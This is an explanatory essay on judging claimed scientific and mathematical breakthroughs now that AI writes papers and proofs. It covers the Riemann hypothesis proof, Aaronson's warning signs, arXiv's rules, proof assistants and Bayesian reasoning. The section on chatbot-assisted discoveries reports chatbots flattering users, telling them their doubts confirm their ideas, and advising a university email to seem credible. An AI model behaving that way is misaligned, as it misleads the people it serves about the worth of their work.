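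Yates (2026) handled the news well in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On Friday, the day of the announcement, he called it a claimed proof and said that experts still had to check that the statement proved in Lean really was the Riemann hypothesis. On Saturday, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Doubt was sensible before that endorsement, but anyone who still doubted the proof by Saturday night needed a specific objection.

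"They said this about Erdős too" was not a good reason to doubt Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Erdős claim failed because the solutions had already been published. Bloom's "open" problems were obscure enough for that to go unnoticed, but an earlier correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been noticed, since its author could have collected a million dollars. Weil had also asked readers to trust OpenAI's description of what GPT-5 had done, whereas the results of the checks on Alpöge's proof did not depend on who had written it.

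The proof refutes the view that language models can only repeat their training data, but not the view that they need expert guidance. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) gave AI the credit in its headline, but Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics protect their claims with immunising strategies, as promoters do. The most familiar is to change the goal after a machine has reached it. Someone says that chess requires real intelligence, then says after a computer wins that chess was only ever calculation. Another is to use words that no result could contradict. "It's just pattern matching" predicts nothing if it applies equally well to a wrong answer, a right answer and a new theorem. Dreyfus used a third strategy in his reply about chess, when he reinterpreted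 a sentence that readers had naturally taken as a forecast, and said it was a remark about the past.

Changing a test can also be legitimate. People once believed that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but couldn't do anything else, so the belief was false. After that, it made sense to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, provided sceptics admitted that the machine had done what they said it couldn't.

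François Chollet, a French AI researcher, set a good example for sceptics. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that tests whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Language models did badly on it for years. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 75.7%, above the human average of 64.2% cited by the Centre for Future Generations. Chollet acknowledged that this was real progress. In 2025 he released a harder version, before anyone knew how later models would score on it, and continued to accept the old result.

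A fair correction also identifies a fault that anyone can check. OpenAI's engineers could point to tests in SWE-bench Verified that required a function name that was not given in the problem. That fault existed whatever a model scored. A critic who decides a test is meaningless only after a machine passes it should be able to explain why it seemed meaningful before.

### Where sceptics still have a case

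The best current argument against expecting too much from AI is that its most impressive results come from fields where a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every 1,000 attempts. If it tries 5,000 times and a proof assistant rejects the failures, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. If it drafts business strategies with the same success rate, no software can pick out the good ones, so a manager would have to read hundreds of bad drafts to find a good one. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that AI can do work that is hard to check.

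A correct answer may also explain very little. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why, and they often value a proof mainly for its ideas.

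Reliability is another real weakness. Even the best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues were much worse at being right every time than at being right once. Marcus often makes this complaint, which doesn't depend on his view of scaling. He also doubts that AI companies can earn enough to justify their costs. He could be right about that even if the technology keeps improving, just as investors in railways lost money while the railways improved.

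Sceptics can also reasonably expect the next famous problem to take longer. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, had predicted that nobody would soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. After the Navier–Stokes result, a reader asked why not, since the proof might be just a very long combination of familiar ideas. Neither can be sure, but a proof would settle the disagreement. Dreyfus's boundary was harder to test because he never said exactly where it was.

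## Do the warning signs of a false breakthrough still work?

The warning signs in a paper's argument still work, but most of those in its presentation don't. If the same reasoning would also prove something false, the proof is wrong, whoever wrote it. Clumsy prose and amateurish typesetting used to be good clues, but anyone can now use a language model to produce a paper that looks professional. Software can check the proofs of some mathematical claims, though somebody still has to make sure that the statement proved matches the headline claim.

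### Why experts need quick filters

In January 2008 several people asked the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a new paper. Its author claimed to have solved a famous open problem by finding a fast way to tell whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Aaronson hadn't read it, and said that reading every such paper would leave him no time for anything else. Three readers of his blog thought it looked good, and László Babai, a leading expert on the problem, put aside all his other work to study it. The paper contained a mistake, and the author retracted it.

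The episode led Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, to ask how someone can decide in ten minutes whether a paper is worth reading. A reader who is too strict may turn away another Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian clerk whose letters astonished a Cambridge mathematician in 1913. A reader who is too generous will spend a lifetime correcting cranks. Aaronson's signs fall into two groups:

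| Signs a reader can spot without following the argument | Signs that require following it |
|---|---|
| The authors don't use TeX, the typesetting software that most mathematicians use | The authors misunderstand the question |
| They refer to little or no earlier work | The argument seems to prove something much stronger, and perhaps false |
| They spend pages on textbook material | It conflicts with a known impossibility result |
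| They dwell on practical or philosophical consequences | It goes straight into technicalities without a new idea |
| They promise a proof at the start but write "seems to work" by the end | The techniques look too weak for the problem |

Aaronson thought that the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though he gave no data. Using TeX doesn't show whether the mathematics is right, and Lov Grover, who found the best quantum search method, didn't use it. The test worked because people trained in the field had usually learned TeX and most cranks hadn't.

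He considered the last sign in the right-hand column the hardest to apply but often decisive. Suppose a friend in Boston blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and then says you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but the car never crossed an ocean, so you are probably in Chinatown.

The signs still leave room for disagreement. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists published a fast method for determining without error whether a number is prime. One of Aaronson's readers thought their paper, which was correct, showed three of the ten signs. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it, and a reason nobody had thought of it earlier.

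### Arguments that prove too much

The second sign in the right-hand column is especially useful for P versus NP. Most researchers believe that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Someone could prove this by showing that no fast method exists for solving a puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has a list of statements (A, B, C and so on) that can each be true or false, and a list of rules that each offer three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to choose which statements are true so that every rule is satisfied at once.

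With 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, or about a million trillion trillion. People who try to prove that 3SAT is hard often argue that a program has to rule out each combination separately, which would take far too long.

The same argument applies to 2SAT, in which each rule has only two options. It also has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but a program can solve it quickly. Suppose the program sets A to true. The rule "A is false, or C is true" then forces C to be true, which may force other statements in turn. If this leads to a contradiction, A must be false. If it doesn't, the program can keep all those values and move on to a statement that has no value yet. It never has to try every combination, so the argument fails for 2SAT and can't be valid for 3SAT either.

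XOR-SAT is another useful test of a claimed proof that P≠NP. Each rule in an XOR-SAT problem requires the number of true statements in a small group to be odd or even, and a program can solve the rules much as schoolchildren solve simultaneous equations. If the proof's argument would also show that XOR-SAT is hard, the reader knows it contains a mistake without having to find it. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson writes that he is fairly sure this kind of check has refuted every attempt he has seen.

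### Deolalikar's proof

On August 6, 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, emailed other researchers what he said was a proof that P is not equal to NP. It was 103 pages long, according to MIT News' *3 questions*, and looked far better than most attempts. Aaronson, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, called it well written and said it discussed the problem's history and difficulties competently. Without studying it in detail, he promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the million-dollar prize for solving the problem if Deolalikar won it.

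Lance Fortnow, another of the 22 people who received the email, explains in Computational Complexity's *But This One Is Different* (2010) that he gave up on the paper because of one sentence about what the results of any fast program "must" look like. Many failed proofs assume that a program has to work in a particular way. Someone might argue, for example, that adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions, overlooking that 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2 gives the answer at once.

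*The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) describes two serious problems that other researchers found in Deolalikar's paper within about a week. The logician Neil Immerman noticed that Deolalikar's argument covered only some fast programs, but proving that 3SAT has no fast solution requires ruling out all of them.

Deolalikar had also relied on how a puzzle's solutions are spread among all possible combinations. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist, showed why this can't be enough. Suppose one solution to a puzzle is that A is true, B is false and C is true. Now swap "true" and "false" for A and C throughout the rules. The solutions are as far apart as before, but one of them is now "all false". If somebody changes every solvable puzzle in this way, a program can solve them all by trying "all false" first. An argument based only on the spread of solutions would imply that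 these easy puzzles are hard.

Terence Tao, commenting on Lipton and Regan's article, compared Deolalikar's proof to a blueprint for a revolutionary car. The critics had found that, according to the blueprint, the car would run just as well on tap water, and the inventor seemed to reply that everybody knows cars can't run on water. Tao also thought Deolalikar would probably have found the difficulty himself if he had precisely defined his central concept.

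The paper's good appearance misled people partly because most of it was sound. In *P NP buzz*, the logician Alasdair Urquhart (2010) estimated that at least 75% of the paper was general remarks and known material, and he found nothing wrong with that part. But in the section with the proof, one crucial proposition was left unproved.

Aaronson's success is weaker evidence for his signs than it may seem, because he published the eight signs only after other people had found the flaws. He apologised for not giving reasons along with his bet. He also admitted that he had been suspicious partly because the proof relied on descriptive complexity, a branch of logic in which he thought people easily fool themselves. A specialist objected that this was unfair to the subject. Aaronson agreed, and compared it to profiling passengers at airports, but still thought that a proof relying on descriptive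 complexity was more likely to contain a mistake.

Some people who commented on Fortnow's article found such quick dismissals arrogant and preferred Tao's patience. Another commenter pointed to a list of 59 earlier proofs that claimed to settle the question one way or the other, and asked which of them deserved the same attention. Both attitudes were useful, because the filters saved most experts a week's work, but only the people who read the paper could explain what was wrong with it. A reader's comment on *An Update on Vinay Deolalikar's Proof* (Lipton, 2010) reported that Deolalikar had sent a revised version to a journal, but the problem is still open.

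### The crackpot index

The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote the best-known joke version of such a list. NZ Skeptics reprinted an early form of it as *The Crackpot Index* (1993). The 1998 version of *The Crackpot Index* starts each theory at −5 points, then adds 1 point for every statement widely agreed to be false, 5 for each word in capital letters, 20 for suggesting that you deserve a Nobel prize and 40 for comparing yourself to Galileo. The highest single score, 50, is for a revolutionary theory that makes no testable predictions.

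Apart from that last item, most of the points are for tone. A modest physicist whose whole theory rests on one false statement would score −4. A physicist with a correct theory would score 55 if he named it after himself, compared himself favourably to Newton and asked for a Nobel prize. Baez didn't mean the index as a serious measurement, but readers recognised the kind of person it described. Until recently, people who knew little physics also tended not to know how physicists write.

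### What language models changed

Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. He told Ranjit Singh (2025) that, on a hike together, his son asked a chatbot a few questions about publicising a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes they had a complete paper in LaTeX, a popular form of TeX, with figures and references but no real content. The chatbot also advised using a university email address, because arXiv treats one as a sign of credibility.

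arXiv's moderators used to reject many bad papers after one look, because the authors obviously didn't know the field. Ginsparg says that this no longer works for papers written with AI. The abstract and even single paragraphs can seem reasonable, and the gaps appear only when someone follows the logic. Authors may also make a grand claim in the introduction and never return to it in the conclusion.

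In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million papers posted on three sites, including arXiv, between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained software to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, then compared authors who had started using one with similar authors who hadn't. The users' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on a biology site and 60% on a site for the social sciences and humanities. Depending on the site and the author's background, the increase ranged from 23.7% to 89.3%. It was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because writing in English had taken them more time.

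The researchers also measured how complex each paper's writing was, counting long sentences and long words as complex. Among papers that people had written themselves, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with AI, the more complex ones were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

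This doesn't prove that using AI makes research worse. The software checked only abstracts, and it probably missed papers whose authors had carefully edited the AI's text. The papers it flagged may therefore include a disproportionate number by careless authors, which could explain part of the reversal. The study also ended before today's much better models appeared. But readers usually don't know how the authors wrote a new paper, so they can now infer very little about the research from polished, complicated prose.

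Peer reviewers can be fooled too. The journal *Physics Letters B* published a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu based on an idea from GPT-5. Woit writes in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, took a while to realise it was nonsense. A reader of Woit's blog explained that the paper uses criteria for something other than what it claims to show. Sabine Hossenfelder, also a physicist, thought "nonsense" was too harsh, though she hadn't yet read the paper in detail.

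### Discoveries made with a chatbot

Many of the people who send in such papers aren't trying to cheat. Ginsparg mentioned news reports of a man who spent three weeks certain he had discovered a new branch of mathematics, after a chatbot kept encouraging him. He says the increase in rejected papers comes mainly from people new to arXiv.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, offers advice to people in this position and lists some common features of their cases. The person has usually had a long conversation with a chatbot that praises the idea, has published no research in the field, and combines several subjects using words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The chatbot may also have told the person that having doubts shows the idea is right. This is an immunising strategy, because doubt and confidence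 would then both count in the idea's favour.

The advice has three steps:

1. Show the work to a different model with its memory turned off, and ask for a critical review without saying whose work it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and don't take it back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.
2. State a specific prediction that could turn out to be false, publish it along with the planned analysis, and then run the experiment.
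3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, say what tests it passed, and politely ask other people for comments.

Hiding the author's identity from the second model is sensible, because chatbots tend to flatter whoever they are talking to. But the second model can make mistakes too, so its approval is weak evidence. Its review is more useful if it points to a particular error, such as adding two quantities with different units, which the person can then check.

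One reader objected that the second step is too narrow, since scientists also do good work by observing or by explaining existing results. The reader suggested asking whether people know the current state of the field they claim to have advanced. The author admits that the second step doesn't suit pure mathematics. The author also warns against rejecting an idea just because a chatbot was involved, since scientists use language models for many kinds of sound work.

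### arXiv's new rules

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers.

arXiv has responded by punishing carelessness and limiting numbers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted a model's output without checking it. Examples include references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Some suspended authors will then have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

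An invented reference is a good warning sign, because anyone can check whether the paper exists, and an author who checked the text would have removed it. But a false theory can have accurate references. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, expects tools for detecting AI text to become outdated quickly as models improve and authors adapt.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science people can post now depends on how much time the moderators have, and points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. The limit prevents a careful researcher from posting three good results in the same month, but it doesn't prevent anyone from posting a single false breakthrough.

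### What a proof assistant can check

In mathematics, a proof assistant can check a proof without regard to its style or author. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language. The software accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked.

In 2008, Aaronson expected some people to object that nobody would need his ten signs if everyone wrote proofs that a computer could check. He answered that there would also be fewer serious accidents if everyone wore a seat belt, but doctors still have to treat the injured. One of his readers wondered whether a difficult modern result could be proved this way. Researchers can now do this with AI, and Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

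A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement means what people say it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. This is a deliberate convention, but someone who forgets it can prove a formula that differs from the one in the textbooks.

A bad definition can let a proof pass in Lean without proving the intended theorem. Suppose a programmer wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines an even number as one that equals twice itself. Only 0 fits that definition. The statement is then true because no "even" number above 2 exists to contradict it, and Lean will accept a very short proof, but a headline saying "Goldbach's conjecture proved in Lean" would be false.

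To check such a claim, a reader therefore needs to read the statement and every definition it uses, which may take far less time than reading the proof. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, so the reader can see whether the author has assumed something that needed proving.

Proof-checking software also accepts correct proofs of trivial facts, so passing its check doesn't show that a result matters. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a paper by Tao that *LLM research* summarises, argues that mathematicians have several aims, including understanding the world and building a community. If AI produces huge numbers of proofs that nobody reads, it may solve many problems without advancing either aim.

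### 722 papers in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and said that they solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated each result took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and warned readers that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes.

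The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error was in one manuscript and that the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

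The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the total, don't give the error rate, because nobody could have checked all 722 manuscripts in a day. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a proof assistant could check. The other 55%, roughly 400 manuscripts, had no such code. If a specialist needs a week to check each of those, checking them all will take about eight years of work.

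The older signs hardly help in choosing where to start, since one model wrote all 722 manuscripts. A mathematician could reasonably begin with a formal proof whose statement is short enough to read, or with a result that several other manuscripts depend on. OpenAI's response to the error is also informative, because within a day the company published an explanation of the gap in each withdrawn paper, as honest researchers do.

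A group of professional mathematicians criticised the release for a different reason. The group said mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, called the mass publication a display of power, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. These objections are about the company's behaviour and the purpose of mathematics, so they would apply even if every proof were correct.

### Choosing which signs to use

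Good typesetting, fluent English and a long list of references no longer count for much in a paper's favour, since a crank can produce all three in minutes. Their absence doesn't count for much against it either, since an elderly expert may never have learned TeX. A boastful tone is still a mildly bad sign, but an author can ask a chatbot to remove it. A reader can learn more from the references by looking up two or three to check that they exist and support the author's claims.

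Comparing a paper's abstract with its conclusion is still useful, and it takes little expertise to see whether the author delivered what the abstract promised. Ginsparg's description suggests that papers written with AI often fail this check.

The signs that require following the argument mostly still work. If a claimed proof that 3SAT has no efficient algorithm works equally well for 2SAT, which has one, the proof is wrong, however well a language model has written it up. Readers who don't know the field may even be able to use a language model to find a simpler problem to try the argument on.

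Aaronson's warning about papers without a new idea has become less reliable, though. He reasoned that if standard techniques could solve a famous problem, somebody would already have solved it. That reasoning is still sensible for a problem that hundreds of people have attempted. But a model that works through 4,000 problems may find some that were open only because almost nobody had tried the standard techniques on them.

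Busy readers may judge papers by the author's reputation instead, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may do the same as other signals fail. This would hurt unknown researchers and those outside famous universities, including many of the non-native English speakers whom language models have helped most. Even in 2010, Aaronson advised against checking credentials, because mathematicians had made catastrophic mistakes that way.

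Outsiders can make their claims easier to judge by offering something quick to check. Eric Lu didn't need a reputation when he posted a factor of RSA-260, because anyone could check it by division. A mathematician without a university post can now provide a Lean proof with a short statement and clear definitions. In other fields, an outsider can publish a precise prediction before running an experiment, along with instructions that a stranger could use to repeat it.

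## How much should a new claim change one's mind?

A new claim should change someone's mind a lot only if the evidence for it would be unlikely if the claim were false. People often ask only whether the evidence fits the claim, which is a much weaker test. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. His correct answers fitted the claim that he could count, but he was reacting to the questioner's tiny unconscious movements, so he could give the same answers without knowing any arithmetic. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answers, Hans usually failed.

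### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule turns this idea into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 5% chance of being true has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

To see why this works, write T for "the claim is true", F for "the claim is false" and C for "the result looks convincing". P(C | T) means the probability of C if T holds. The probability that T and C both hold is P(T) × P(C | T), but it is also P(C) × P(T | C). These must be equal, so P(T | C) = P(T) × P(C | T) ÷ P(C). The same is true with F in place of T. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(C) and leaves the rule:

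P(T | C) ÷ P(F | C) = [P(T) ÷ P(F)] × [P(C | T) ÷ P(C | F)]

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives an example in which a true claim produces a convincing result 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 2, or 45. Suppose that 5% of claims of this kind are true. The prior, which is the probability before anyone sees the evidence, is then 5%, or odds of 1:19. A convincing result multiplies those odds by 45, to 45:19, so the claim now has about a 70% chance of being true.

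The 2% matters much more than the 90%. If true claims always produced a convincing result, the ratio would rise only from 45 to 50, and the final probability from 70% to 72%. If false claims produced one 20% of the time instead of 2%, the ratio would fall to 4.5 and the probability to 19%. Kamitani and Shirakawa make an exception for fields such as psychology, where experiments are often too small to detect real effects reliably. In those fields, the chance that a true claim produces a convincing result can be far below 90%, and raising it helps a lot.

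### The best of 20 tries

Now suppose that a team tries 20 independent analyses and reports only the best. With a false claim, each analysis has a 98% chance of failing to convince. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so a false claim produces a convincing result 33% of the time. With a true claim, at least one of the 20 is almost certain to succeed. This is what happens to 1,000 claims, 50 of them true:

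| | Number of claims | Convincing after one try | Convincing after the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| False | 950 | 19 | 316 |
| Share of convincing claims that are true | | 70% | 14% |

The likelihood ratio has fallen from 45 to about 3. (Kamitani and Shirakawa keep the figure for true claims at 90%, which gives a ratio of 2.7 and a probability of 12%.) After 35 tries, a false claim is more likely than not to produce at least one convincing result. The published result can look the same whether the team tried once or 20 times, so a reader who doesn't know the number of tries can't tell whether the claim's probability is 70% or 14%. The same arithmetic explains false findings from testing many traits and lucky scores from entering a leaderboard many times.

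Data leakage has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that test answers leaked into the analysis. Suppose also that a leak makes a false claim look convincing 80% of the time. The false-positive rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80%, or 9.8%. The ratio falls to about 9 and the final probability to 33%, even though there was probably no leak.

For the same reason, a tiny probability in a statistical report is rarely as strong evidence as it looks. A researcher may calculate that luck would produce a result only once in a million attempts. But if one false claim in 100 gets a result like that through fraud or an unnoticed mistake, the ratio can't be much above 100. Statistical significance only accounts for luck, and Toner-Rodgers's invented study of materials scientists had many statistically significant results.

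### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa use "phantom evidence" to mean the gap between how strong evidence seems and how strong it is. They think generative AI widens this gap because developers train it to produce things people find plausible.

In their example, someone sees a detailed output that matches the right answer and assumes that the program could have produced any of a million outputs. The chance of a lucky match would then be one in a million, and the likelihood ratio would be 900,000. But the program keeps producing the same few kinds of convincing output, so it matches by luck about one time in 50, and the true ratio is 45. The evidence is therefore 20,000 times weaker than it seemed, or more than 300,000 times weaker if somebody also picked the best of 20 tries.

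They apply this to software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. Modern image generators make realistic pictures whatever the scan contains. If a reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time when the method works and 90% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio of the two is 1.06, and a realistic picture hardly changes a 5% prior probability that the method works. A better test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the picture the person saw from 100 candidates. If a working method succeeds 90% of the time and a useless one 1% of the time, the ratio is 90, and a success raises the probability from 5% to 83%.

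Poor reconstructions can pass even that test. In a reanalysis of another group's study, Kamitani and Shirakawa's team found that reconstructions differed greatly from the original pictures but still passed a two-way identification test about 75% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The test compared pictures using the same features that the software had used to build them. On a separate measure based on pixels, the match was close to chance. The reanalysis was still under review, and Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that they co-wrote it, which means it isn't independent support for their argument.

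Once a team has recorded its data, sharper pictures and smoother prose add no evidence about whether its claim is true. A grade from a second AI model adds none either if that model is given only the first one's output and rates the same things as plausible. The grade can add evidence if the second model has something independent to check against, such as a reference answer.

How much people overestimate the evidence depends on how many possible outputs they imagined. Someone who imagined a thousand instead of a million would have overestimated it by a factor of 20, not 20,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this, and also that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The more useful number is how often the whole procedure produces a convincing result when there is nothing to find, because people can measure that.

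### Measuring and lowering the false-positive rate

Negative controls measure the false-positive rate directly. The brain-scan team could give its software scans paired with the wrong pictures and count how often judges were still impressed. The team has to repeat everything it did the first time, including choosing the best result. In the 20-tries example, running one analysis on the control would give a false-positive rate of 2%, whereas running all 20 and keeping the best would give the true rate of 33%.

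A few controls don't prove much. A procedure that produces a false positive 14% of the time still has about a one-in-20 chance of producing none in 20 controls. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 controls with no false positives. Controls can also remove a confounder along with the supposed effect, as shuffling the labels did in Wu and Zhang's study.

Preregistration lowers the rate. Before seeing the results, the researchers publish which analysis they will run and what will count as success. If they keep to the plan, they get one try instead of 20, and the ratio in the example rises from 3 back to 45. But preregistration doesn't prevent leakage, because a team can honestly register a plan that contains it.

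Independent replication is especially useful when nobody knows how many tries the first team made. Suppose a claim has only a 14% chance of being true because the first team reported the best of 20 tries. A second team then runs one planned test, in which a convincing result is 45 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A convincing result raises the probability to 88%. A failure lowers it to below 2%, because true claims fail such a test 10% of the time and false ones 98% of the time.

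Dated predictions are useful for claims that nobody can test immediately. A good prediction specifies the result, the deadline and who will judge it. Suppose a company says that its AI can design battery materials that chemists can make. It could publish ten designs and predict that an outside laboratory will make at least five of them by the end of 2027. If the chance of success is 60% when the company is right and 5% when it is wrong, success is 12 times as likely when it is right. Someone who started at 50% should then move to 92% after a success. After a failure, that person should drop only to 30%, because the prediction had a 40% chance of failing even if the company was right.

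A safe prediction provides much less evidence than a risky one. "AI companies will release better models next year" is likely to come true whether or not any particular claim about AI is right. The forecaster also has to publish every prediction, because if someone makes 20 and later mentions only the best one, its success may just be luck.

### Disputed priors and shared mistakes

People often can't agree on a prior. One reader may think that 5% of claims like this are true and another 20%, and there may be no record of similar claims to settle it. This table shows the probability that readers with different priors should reach:

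| Prior | After a result with a ratio of 3 | After a result with a ratio of 45 | After two independent results with a ratio of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 31% | 95% |
| 5% | 14% | 70% | 99% |
| 20% | 43% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The four readers disagree almost as much after seeing weak evidence as they did before, but strong evidence brings them close together. So when two people disagree about a claim, designing a better test is often more productive than arguing about the prior.

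The likelihood ratio isn't fully objective either, because a claim can be false in many ways, and some of them would produce the evidence more often than others. Clever Hans's answers were strong evidence against the theory that he was tapping at random, but no evidence against the theory that he was watching the questioner. Critics therefore help by proposing a specific, testable alternative.

Multiplying ratios, as in the last column of the table, is right only if the two results could not have gone wrong for the same reason. If both teams used the same faulty data and the first wrongly confirmed a false claim, the second would almost certainly do so too. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for a simple case in which every pair of results has the same correlation, *r*. In that case, *n* results count as only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, 100 results count as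 about nine, and 1,000 count as about ten. Many successes from one program may therefore be little more convincing than a few.

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is correct in terms of odds, since a claim with a prior of one in 10,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach an even chance. That evidence can come from several less striking results. Three independent results with a ratio of 22 each are enough, because 22 × 22 × 22 is 10,648.

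Critics can also use the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" to defend a prejudice, by calling any unwelcome claim extraordinary and then rejecting any evidence for it as too ordinary. Computer vision specialists could have dismissed the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest this way. But a low prior can be reasonable. Past failures are a good reason to doubt a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis until independent checkers accept it.

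To use the saying fairly, a critic should state a prior, explain where it comes from, and name a result that would change their mind. No evidence can change a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI systems receive all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask the patient, order tests, and revise their theories as the results come in.

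According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who could use textbooks and online references were right 36% of the time, and those who couldn't were right 22% of the time. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

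The study supports the narrow claim that the system beats individual general doctors at naming the diagnosis in simulated cases. Luck can't explain the gap, since with 304 cases it would typically move a score of 83% by no more than about four percentage points either way. But Microsoft called its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which suggests a system better than the best doctors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that specialists or whole teams usually handle such difficult cases, and that the study didn't include them. Including them could make a large difference. In *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, LaGrego (2026) reports that in one study an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but not as well as experts.

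The baseline had already improved since Microsoft's first announcement. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system was right in up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the doctors' rate. The doctors scored about 20%, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). In the 2026 study, the system was only 2.3 times as accurate as the doctors who had references. Its score had hardly changed, so the ratio fell mostly because the doctors worked in conditions closer to normal.

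Contamination is a serious possibility, because the journal publishes these cases together with their diagnoses, and a language model may have read them during training. But to explain the whole gap, the system would have to have memorised about 73% of the cases, assuming it got all of those right and did no better than the doctors' 36% on the rest. If it had memorised half, it would still have been right on 66% of the others. Microsoft could test for contamination by comparing the system's accuracy on cases published before and after the underlying model's training ended.

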